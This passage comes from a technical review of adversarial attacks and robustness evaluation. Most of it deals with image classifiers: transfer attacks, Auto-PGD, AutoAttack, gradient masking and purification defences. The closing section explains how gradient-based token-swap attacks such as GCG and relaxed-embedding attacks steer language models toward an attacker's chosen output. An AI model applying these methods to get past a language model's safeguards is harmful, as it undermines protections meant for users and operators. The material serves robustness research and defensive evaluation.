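Attacks that are stronger on the surrogate do not necessarily transfer better. In 2026, Tao and colleagues computed examples on ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255 and found these success rates:

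| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 99.5% | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.7% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 99.8% | 56.8% | 31.0% |
| OPS | 99.5% | 98.2% | 88.8% |

OPS applies randomly chosen transformations to the image at each step. All five attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time, but their success on Inception v3 ranged from 13.9% to 98.2%. An attack can fool the surrogate without reaching a high loss, so higher maxima might still help transfer, but the table provides no evidence that searching the surrogate's surface more thoroughly improves it.

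A shared direction is also only a partial explanation. The cosine between two networks' gradients is the same whichever network the attacker uses as the surrogate, but ordinary attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 almost four times as often as from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121. Averaging also barely improved the transfer of examples from LeNet, a small network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary is too different from those of more accurate networks.

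### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, combined averaging with momentum. Let G(x) be the average gradient at 20 random points around x, with each pixel up to 1.5 times the limit away. They define the "gradient variance" as

V(x) = G(x) − ∇L(x).

Despite its name, this is a vector that measures how far the gradient at x differs from the average nearby. The attack adds the correction from the previous point to the current gradient. It then divides the result by the sum of its absolute entries, adds it to the momentum total, and takes a signed step. Before the division, the corrected gradient is

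∇L(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁) = G(xₜ₋₁) + ∇L(xₜ) − ∇L(xₜ₋₁).

If the fluctuations at the two points were unrelated, subtracting one gradient from the other would add noise. Momentum removes most of this noise. With μ = 1, and leaving aside the division, the gradients at earlier points cancel in the running total, which becomes

G(x₀) + G(x₁) + … + G(xₜ₋₁) + ∇L(xₜ).

Variance tuning is therefore close to ordinary momentum applied to averaged gradients, plus the newest unaveraged one.

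Wang and He ran their attacks for ten steps and let each pixel change by at most 16 levels. Adding variance tuning to the momentum attack raised the success rate of examples made on Inception v3 from 43.6% to 71.7% against Inception v4, and from 6.2% to 17.5% against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Success on Inception v3 stayed at 100%. However, variance tuning needs 21 gradients per step instead of one, and Wang and He did not give the plain momentum attack extra gradients to compensate.

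Nesterov momentum computes the gradient a little further ahead, in the direction of the running total of past gradients. It needs no extra gradients and raised the rate of transfer to Inception v4 from 43.6% to 51.7%. Adding variance tuning brought the rate to 76.5%. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning* (2023) describes another variant, which samples several points in an inner loop at each step and moves along their average gradient.

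### Auto-PGD

Shorter steps keep an attack from overshooting a smooth peak in the loss, but an attack that takes short steps from the start may run out of iterations before it has explored much of the allowed set.

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to make this choice automatically. It starts with a step size η of twice the limit, long enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. Each step combines a new signed move with part of the previous one:

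z = clip(xₖ + η·sign(∇L(xₖ)))

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The attack also remembers the point with the highest loss so far. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

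After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point it has found. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. There are 19 steps between the first two, so at least 15 of them must raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. The second condition detects attacks that cycle, where most steps may raise the loss without exceeding its previous best.

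The intervals get shorter because the attack is meant to explore widely at first and then refine its best result. With a larger iteration budget, the attack explores for longer, so the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with a fixed step size, the loss usually levelled off early, whichever size they chose.

Auto-PGD can use any loss, including Croce and Hein's own, described earlier, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class t:

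−(z_y − z_t)/(z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2),

where z_y is the correct class's logit and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest. The untargeted version divides by z₁ − z₃. If the attack kept that denominator and aimed at the class with the third-highest logit, the loss would equal −1 for as long as the network was right, and its gradient would be zero.

They compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 networks trained to resist changes under a per-pixel limit. The six were PGD with and without momentum, each with steps of a tenth of the limit, a quarter of it, and twice the limit. Every attack took 100 steps from each of five starting points. The table compares Auto-PGD with the best of the six on each network, and with the fixed-step attack that most often did best, momentum with quarter-limit steps:

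| Loss | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six | Average robust accuracy, fixed steps | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Beating the best of six settings on each network is a demanding test, since an attacker would have to run all six to find the best one. But the average gain over the single best setting was only one to two points, less than half the gain from replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses.

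Auto-PGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on networks where the longest steps, twice the perturbation limit, worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these networks' defences make the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, so very long steps work better as a kind of informed random search.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein then combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack, to form AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune. One version of Auto-PGD uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

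AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 networks from 35 papers on defences. Of the 49 networks without a random component, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

The exception was the network that Qin and colleagues had trained to have a nearly linear loss. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%, compared with the 52.81% they had reported using an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which required far more computation.

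Better step sizes alone would not have exposed most of these errors. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for only 21 of the 49 networks, while the targeted DLR version did so for 45. On one CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, the cross-entropy version measured 69.6% and the targeted version 29.7%. The targeted version uses more computation because it runs once for each of nine target classes, but the gap is far larger than any average gap Croce and Hein found between step-size rules.

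### Do signed momentum attacks converge?

Momentum does not stop fixed-size signed steps from oscillating around a maximum. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) does not settle whether momentum still speeds up convergence and avoids local maxima when an attack rescales each coordinate, as taking the sign does.

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, replaced the sign with a gentler rescaling. A signed attack in effect divides each momentum entry g by its own current size. Their attack, AdaMI, divides it by a size averaged over earlier steps as well:

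v ← β·v + (1 − β)·g²

x ← clip(x + αₜ·g/√v).

The attack does this separately for each pixel and adds a tiny constant to v to avoid dividing by zero. With β = 0, the direction matches that of the signed momentum attack. Suppose β = 0.5 and a pixel's momentum falls from 4 to 1. A signed attack moves the pixel the same distance both times. In AdaMI, v is 8 and then 4.5, so the step-size multiplier falls from 1.41 to 0.47, and the pixel moves less as its momentum weakens.

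Tao, Long and colleagues proved that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave throughout the allowed set. The decaying-step attack that Tao and colleagues introduced in 2026 has a similar guarantee. After T steps, the gap between its loss and the highest loss is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

These guarantees are a poor guide to how the attacks behave in practice. Both theorems assume concavity, which ReLU networks generally violate, and both apply to the average of all the points visited, whereas the attacks return the last one. Both also need step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number, but the 2026 experiments used a constant step size for convenience. Ten steps also give a bound that falls as 1/√T little time to become small.

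### Comparisons at equal budgets

If failure to converge were the main weakness of signed attacks, AdaMI should improve them substantially. In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested it with examples from ResNet-34, a limit of 8/255 and ten steps. AdaGrad, in this table, is a version without momentum that divides each gradient entry by the typical size of its past values:

| Attack | ResNet-34 itself | Inception v3 | Swin-T | Run time |
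|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7% | 20.5% | 12.2% | 21.3 s |
| Auto-PGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 11.5% | not given |
| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 21.4% | 14.4% | 23.5 s |
| Momentum | 100.0% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 20.9 s |
| AdaMI | 100.0% | 38.4% | 28.0% | 23.8 s |
| NCS | 100.0% | 62.8% | 49.5% | 288.4 s |

Adding momentum gained about 16 points on Inception v3, and replacing the sign with AdaMI's rescaling gained only 1.6 more. Auto-PGD transferred no better than PGD, but it had only ten steps in which to adjust its step size.

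NCS, a more elaborate momentum attack, had by far the best transfer, but it took almost 14 times as long as plain momentum for the same number of steps. The changes that transferred best were also the easiest to detect. On a measure of the statistical difference between attacked and original images, PGD scored 13, momentum 30 and NCS 61.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. It limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Unlike the transfer tests, it measured how well an attack works on the network whose gradients the attack uses.

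Its score, called optimality, covers a range of limits instead of a single one. For each attack, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against the limit and measure the area A under the curve. They then take the best result from any attack on each image, which gives a smaller area A*. If B is the area when accuracy never falls at all, the score is

(B − A)/(B − A*).

With B = 0.09, A* = 0.03 and A = 0.033, the score is 95%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%.

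Under a per-pixel limit, targeted Auto-PGD scored highest on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. Untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and 97%. The basic iterative method, from 2016, scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, where it beat untargeted Auto-PGD. Old signed attacks therefore remain competitive with newer ones when given enough steps.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks set the step length independently of the gradient's length, and that none of those ranked first used a fixed step size. Momentum and Adam appeared only occasionally. This is weaker evidence than a test that changes one feature at a time, but it agrees with the transfer experiments, where momentum had its largest effect on success against other networks.

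The same attack could score very differently in different implementations. On ImageNet with a per-pixel limit, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its designers' original code. The library used the DLR loss, while the original code used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the original code and 26% in another library. That library started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the budget too early. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that such details can make a network look far more robust than it is, and advise researchers to check an attack's code before relying on its results.

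## When an attack fails, is the model robust or only hard to optimise against?

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit, or because the gradients do not lead to the ones that exist. Measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers usually change the attack to tell them apart. If a more accurate gradient, a different loss or a search without gradients succeeds, the original result was at least partly due to gradient masking or a badly run attack.

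A defence can mask gradients without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit increase in one pixel's value, and a defence rounds that value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Values of 0.520 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so the slope there is zero and an attack that follows it never moves. But raising the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56 makes it round up to 0.6, which raises the loss by 0.3. Without the defence, the same change would have raised the loss by only 0.12.

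### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results directly from the defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because the arithmetic is unstable. Balduzzi and colleagues had earlier used the same term for correct gradients that become less similar between inputs as a network gets deeper.

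Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences, such as resizing the image by a random amount. Backpropagation then gives the gradient for one random draw, which may be a poor guide to the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵ if each of 50 rounds halves it, and grows by a factor of more than 600 million if each multiplies it by 1.5.

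Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for operations without a useful derivative. The attack runs the defence unchanged to compute the network's output, but replaces the operation with a differentiable stand-in to compute the gradient. If the operation changes the image only slightly, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, as in the straight-through estimator described earlier. In the rounding example, the attack would use the slope of 3 at the rounded pixel and keep raising the pixel until it rounded to 0.6. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The attack worked far less well or not at all when it also used the stand-in to compute the output.

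Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to make the network less linear. Under their own attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.031, the network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA, using a gradual ramp in place of each jump in the encoding, reduced this to zero. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The combination probably did worse because the designers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding itself weakened.

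For random defences, the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws t₁, …, tₖ of the defence:

(∇L(t₁(x)) + … + ∇L(tₖ(x)))/k.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over random draws, much like the averaging attacks used for transfer, but the randomness comes from the defence. Against a network that switches off neurons at random, ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a search over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

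Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on four of these seven, and to 5% and 9% on two others. They only partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative model. The attack on it worked on 45% of images. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training.

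### Masking learned in training

A network can also develop gradient masking during training, even if its design includes no rounding or randomness. Training on one-step attacks lowers the loss at the point a single gradient step reaches. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this can happen without making the network robust. The loss only has to curve so sharply near each image that the first gradient step leads to a harmless input, while the loss stays high elsewhere within the perturbation limit.

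They found such a surface in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on images perturbed by a single signed gradient step towards the least likely class. On an ordinary Inception v3, one such step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average gradient was longer in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the surface had not become flat.

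Tramèr and colleagues then tried an attack that first moves every pixel by half the limit in a random direction, and only then computes a gradient and takes a signed step with the other half. The error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images, with a limit of 16/256, were:

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception-ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
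| Random step, then one signed step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two signed steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |
| One signed step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |

For the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, replacing the first step of a two-step gradient attack with a random step made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was worse than a random direction. This was not true of Inception-ResNet v2. But both networks made more mistakes on adversarial examples computed on Inception v4 than on examples computed with their own gradients. The ordinary network made far fewer mistakes on the Inception v4 examples than on those computed with its own gradients.

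Adversarial training had also weakened the attack itself. Examples computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused errors on 31.1% of images when transferred to the undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of their training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not alter. This reduced the highest error rate under transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0% on Inception-ResNet v2. The network remained vulnerable to iterative attacks that used its own gradients.

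### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can appear within a single pass through the training data. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and found that robust accuracy under PGD could suddenly drop to zero. They called this catastrophic overfitting. Starting each training attack from a random point within the limit prevented the collapse, unless the step was too long. With a limit of 8/255, and with PGD tests of 50 steps and ten restarts, the results were:

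| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| FGSM from the image, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
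| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because they expose the network to changes of every size up to the limit, whereas FGSM from the original image always changes each pixel by the full limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by pushing every pixel in their PGD examples to the limit before training on them. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the size of the changes is not essential.

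"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" argues that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, which keeps a linear approximation of the loss more accurate. A step of 10/255 from a random point often overshoots the perturbation limit, and after clipping, the average perturbation has about the same Euclidean length as a signed step of 7/255. With early stopping, FGSM training with steps of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% reached with random starts and early stopping.

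To track how straight the surface was, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average over many images of

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)),

where η changes each pixel by a random amount within the limit. The alignment is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In one run, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Someone testing only with FGSM would have concluded that the network had become twice as robust.

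Gradients at nearby inputs can agree well in a deep untrained network, as in a ResNet-18, where their alignment was 0.85. The theorem on shattered gradients by Balduzzi and colleagues did not cover this case.

The collapse also occurs in very small networks. In a network with one layer of four filters, one filter turned into an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. A filter like this can change the gradient's direction because noise switches many of its ReLUs on. For a network with a single filter applied to many patches of the image, and equal output weights, the alignment is

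(patches active both times)/√(patches active before × patches active after).

If noise increases the number of active patches from 2 to 50 out of 100, the alignment is at most 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of (1 − alignment) to the training loss. Unlike the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, it depends only on the gradient's direction and not on its length. The average robust accuracies over five CIFAR-10 runs, without early stopping, were:

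| Training method | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random point | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up much of the time that one-step training saves. At 8/255, two-step PGD training without GradAlign did slightly better. GradAlign's advantage over random starts at that limit does not seem to come from masking, since its robust accuracy was also higher under AutoAttack (44.5% compared with 42.8%).

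Random starts mostly postpone the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that random starts delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that they help the network recover once a collapse has begun. In the 2020 paper's experiment, FGSM training without random starts also produced a robust network when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse.

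On ImageNet, by contrast, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation limits of 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. With random starts, it did collapse at 6/255, where robust accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 20.6% without them. They did not repeat these compute-intensive runs with other random seeds.

### Indicators of attack failure

Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs of masking. A one-step attack beats an iterative one, a transfer attack beats one that uses the network's own gradients, or an attack with no limit fails on some images. Published guidelines gave similar advice, but researchers later found faulty evaluations in 13 defences that had appeared after those guidelines. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore turned such signs into six automatic tests:

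| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies strongly very close to the image | Averaging, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
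| Transfer failure | The example fools the surrogate but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the test draws s random points within a small Euclidean distance r of the image and computes

V(x) = min((1/s)·Σ|(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1),

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at each random point. Pintor and colleagues used 100 points and r = 0.001, and the indicator triggers if V is at least 0.1. If the loss at the image is 0.50 and four nearby points give 0.40, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.55, the relative changes are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. V is then 0.15, which triggers the indicator.

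V measures changes in the loss, so it can miss an unstable gradient. At t = 0.5, the earlier function t + 0.01 sin(1000t) changes by at most about 2% within a distance of 0.001, so it would pass the test despite its unstable slope. V is also a poor test for sharp bends further from the image, because its radius r is so small. A per-pixel limit of 8/255 lets an attack move a CIFAR-10 image a distance of more than 1,000r.

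The test for incomplete optimisation divides the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole attack, and flags the attack if the ratio reaches 1%. Silent success is a programming error rather than a property of the loss surface. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries.

They then repeated the evaluations of seven defences already known to have been tested badly, using 100 images for each. They compared the original attack, two versions of Auto-PGD, and an attack repaired according to the indicators. The robust accuracies were:

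| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (very noisy loss) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
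| Neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The original attacks had failed for different reasons. The diverse ensemble had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and 100 steps broke it. The network with k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, had such a noisy loss that the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 random points. For JPEG compression, the original researchers had attacked the network without the compression step and hoped that the examples would also fool the network with it. No indicator triggered for an adversarially trained network, which kept an accuracy of 48% under attack, or for an ordinary network, which fell to 0%.

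Auto-PGD often exposed a weak defence without the attack needing any repairs, but the better loss function varied by defence. The DLR loss worked on defensive distillation because it does not saturate there, but it left the detector with 68% robust accuracy.

A triggered indicator does not prove that a network is less robust than reported. Pintor and colleagues also tested six defences published at leading conferences and found that, for each one, attacks with no limit on the size of the change failed on at least two of ten images. They called all six evaluations unreliable. These attacks can certainly be improved, because an unlimited change could turn any image into one of another class. But Pintor and colleagues did not show that a better attack would lower the networks' robust accuracy within the actual limit.

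### Checks without gradients

Misleading gradients cannot affect an attack that doesn't use gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation limit. If the network misclassifies any of them after a gradient attack has failed, something is wrong with the gradient attack. RobustBench marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks.

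If a gradient-free attack finds no additional adversarial examples, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust, because gradient-free searches are inefficient on inputs with thousands of pixels. Against the logit-squeezing network, for example, the gradient-free attack SPSA, run from one starting point, was far weaker than gradient attacks with many restarts.

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) combined gradients with an idea from gradient-free attacks. Their attack starts from a distant image that the network already assigns to another class, then follows the boundary between the classes towards the original image. It uses gradients only near the boundary, where they are least likely to be flat or misleading. On the network with adversarial logit pairing, accuracy fell to 42.5% under this attack and to 53.3% under PGD. On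 the CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 points. The new attack also beat PGD by 14 points on an ordinary ResNet-50, so a large gap between two attacks does not always mean that a defence has masked the gradients.

Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses and reconstructs images with a neural network. Random noise worked about as well as the gradient, so the gradient contained little useful information. The paper also treats the defence's failure against larger perturbations as a sign of genuine robustness to smaller ones. That is weaker evidence, since an attack can succeed easily when large perturbations are allowed and still miss the few adversarial examples within a smaller limit.

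### Purification defences

All three kinds of obfuscated gradients can occur together in purification, a defence that cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against such defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

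Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every purification step, which takes a lot of memory. The original evaluation of DiffPure avoided this by approximating the gradient, and measured a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient, averaged it over many random draws and used more attack steps, which lowered the figure to 45.83%. Adding further steps and draws did not lower it further.

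Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, also computed exact gradients. Their method keeps only the intermediate images and recalculates one purification step at a time during the backward pass. This doubles the computing time, but the graphics processor needs no more memory for 1,500 steps than for a few. They compared exact gradients with BPDA on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 random draws per gradient for both:

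| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based model purifies an image by taking 1,500 small, noisy steps towards more probable images. It appeared robust almost entirely because the attack used an approximate gradient.

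BPDA exposed many weak defences in 2018, but it can also make a defence look strong. In these tests it treats the whole purifier as the identity function, which is a better approximation for some purifiers than for others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the effects of different purifiers on unaltered images. JPEG compression and simple blurring left the images nearly unchanged, but diffusion models altered their structure, so the identity function is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier.

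Randomness in a defence can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. Using the gradient from a single random draw weakens the attack, which makes the defence look stronger. But if the evaluator stops at the first mistake, the defence can look weaker. Suppose an image has a 5% chance of being misclassified each time it is purified. Over 100 checks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even though the classifier is right 95% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore saved each finished example and purified it 50 times. When they ran DiffAttack on DiffPure and checked the examples this way, robust accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that DiffAttack's designers had reported.

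Some recent defences remove the randomness from purification. *PurSAMERE* (2026) does this and gives the attacker the random seed, which rules out stochastic gradients. However, its white-box test uses BPDA, which only approximates gradients, so the result may still overstate the defence's robustness. *FlowPure* (2025) tested both random and deterministic purifiers with BPDA and with a stronger attack that uses exact gradients. The deterministic versions were more vulnerable. The paper suggests this may be because noise disrupts the attacker's gradients, in which case part of the random versions' advantage could be gradient masking. None of the purifiers it tested was robust enough for practical use against an attacker with full access.

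Even with exact gradients, an attack tests a model only against the kinds of change the attacker considers. *TARO* (2026) reports an attack that changes images in broad, smooth patterns that are hard for diffusion models to remove. It reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. This does not contradict the 41.76% accuracy that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure under a per-pixel limit, because the *TARO* attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes.

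## How well do gradients guide attacks when the input is text?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and computes its output from these vectors. An attacker usually chooses an output and changes the input to lower the loss for that output, as in a targeted attack on an image classifier. Backpropagation gives the gradient of this loss with respect to each vector, as it does for pixels. But the gradient describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in a vector, and an attacker who can only supply text has to replace one token's vector with another's.

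### Jumps between tokens

Suppose each token's vector is a single number, v, and the loss for the attacker's chosen output is

L(v) = 2 − v + v².

The vocabulary has tokens at −1, 0 and 2. The text currently contains the token at 0, where the loss is 2 and the slope is −1. Extrapolating from the slope gives a loss of 0 for the token at 2, but the actual loss there is 4. The loss for the token at −1 is also 4, so neither swap helps.

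This curve is smooth. It has a single minimum at v = 0.5, where the loss is 1.75, and an attacker who could move v freely would reach it by taking short enough steps. With text, the vocabulary determines how long each step is. Linear approximations work as well as they do on images partly because each pixel moves so little.

For vectors with many entries, the same estimate is

change in loss ≈ (new token's vector − old token's vector)·∇L.

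This estimate also has defensive uses. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's written reasoning to make the text less useful for training a copy of the model.

The gradient-based estimate is inaccurate but takes very little compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are two million possible single swaps. One backward pass gives the gradients needed to score them all, while testing each swap would take two million runs of the model.

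### Shortlists, mixtures and free vectors

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these scores only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlist and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss. Suppose the vocabulary in the example also has a token at 0.8. The slope ranks it second, behind the token at 2, but testing both shows that only the token at 0.8 lowers the loss, to 1.84.

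Because the attack makes its final choice using the true loss, the gradient does not have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the backward pass with a gradient predicted from the model's internal state during a forward pass.

A continuous relaxation lets the attacker postpone choosing a token. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. The model receives the average of the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. In the example with three tokens, mixing 75% of the token at 0 with 25% of the token at 2 gives v = 0.5, the best possible value, but the attacker must eventually choose one token, and either choice loses the whole gain.

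The attacker can also change the vectors directly, whether or not the results correspond to tokens. *MixAT* (2025) defines such attacks with a limit on the size of the change, much like the limits on images. Someone typing into a chatbot cannot make these changes, but a developer can during adversarial training, where *MixAT* combines them with ordinary token changes.

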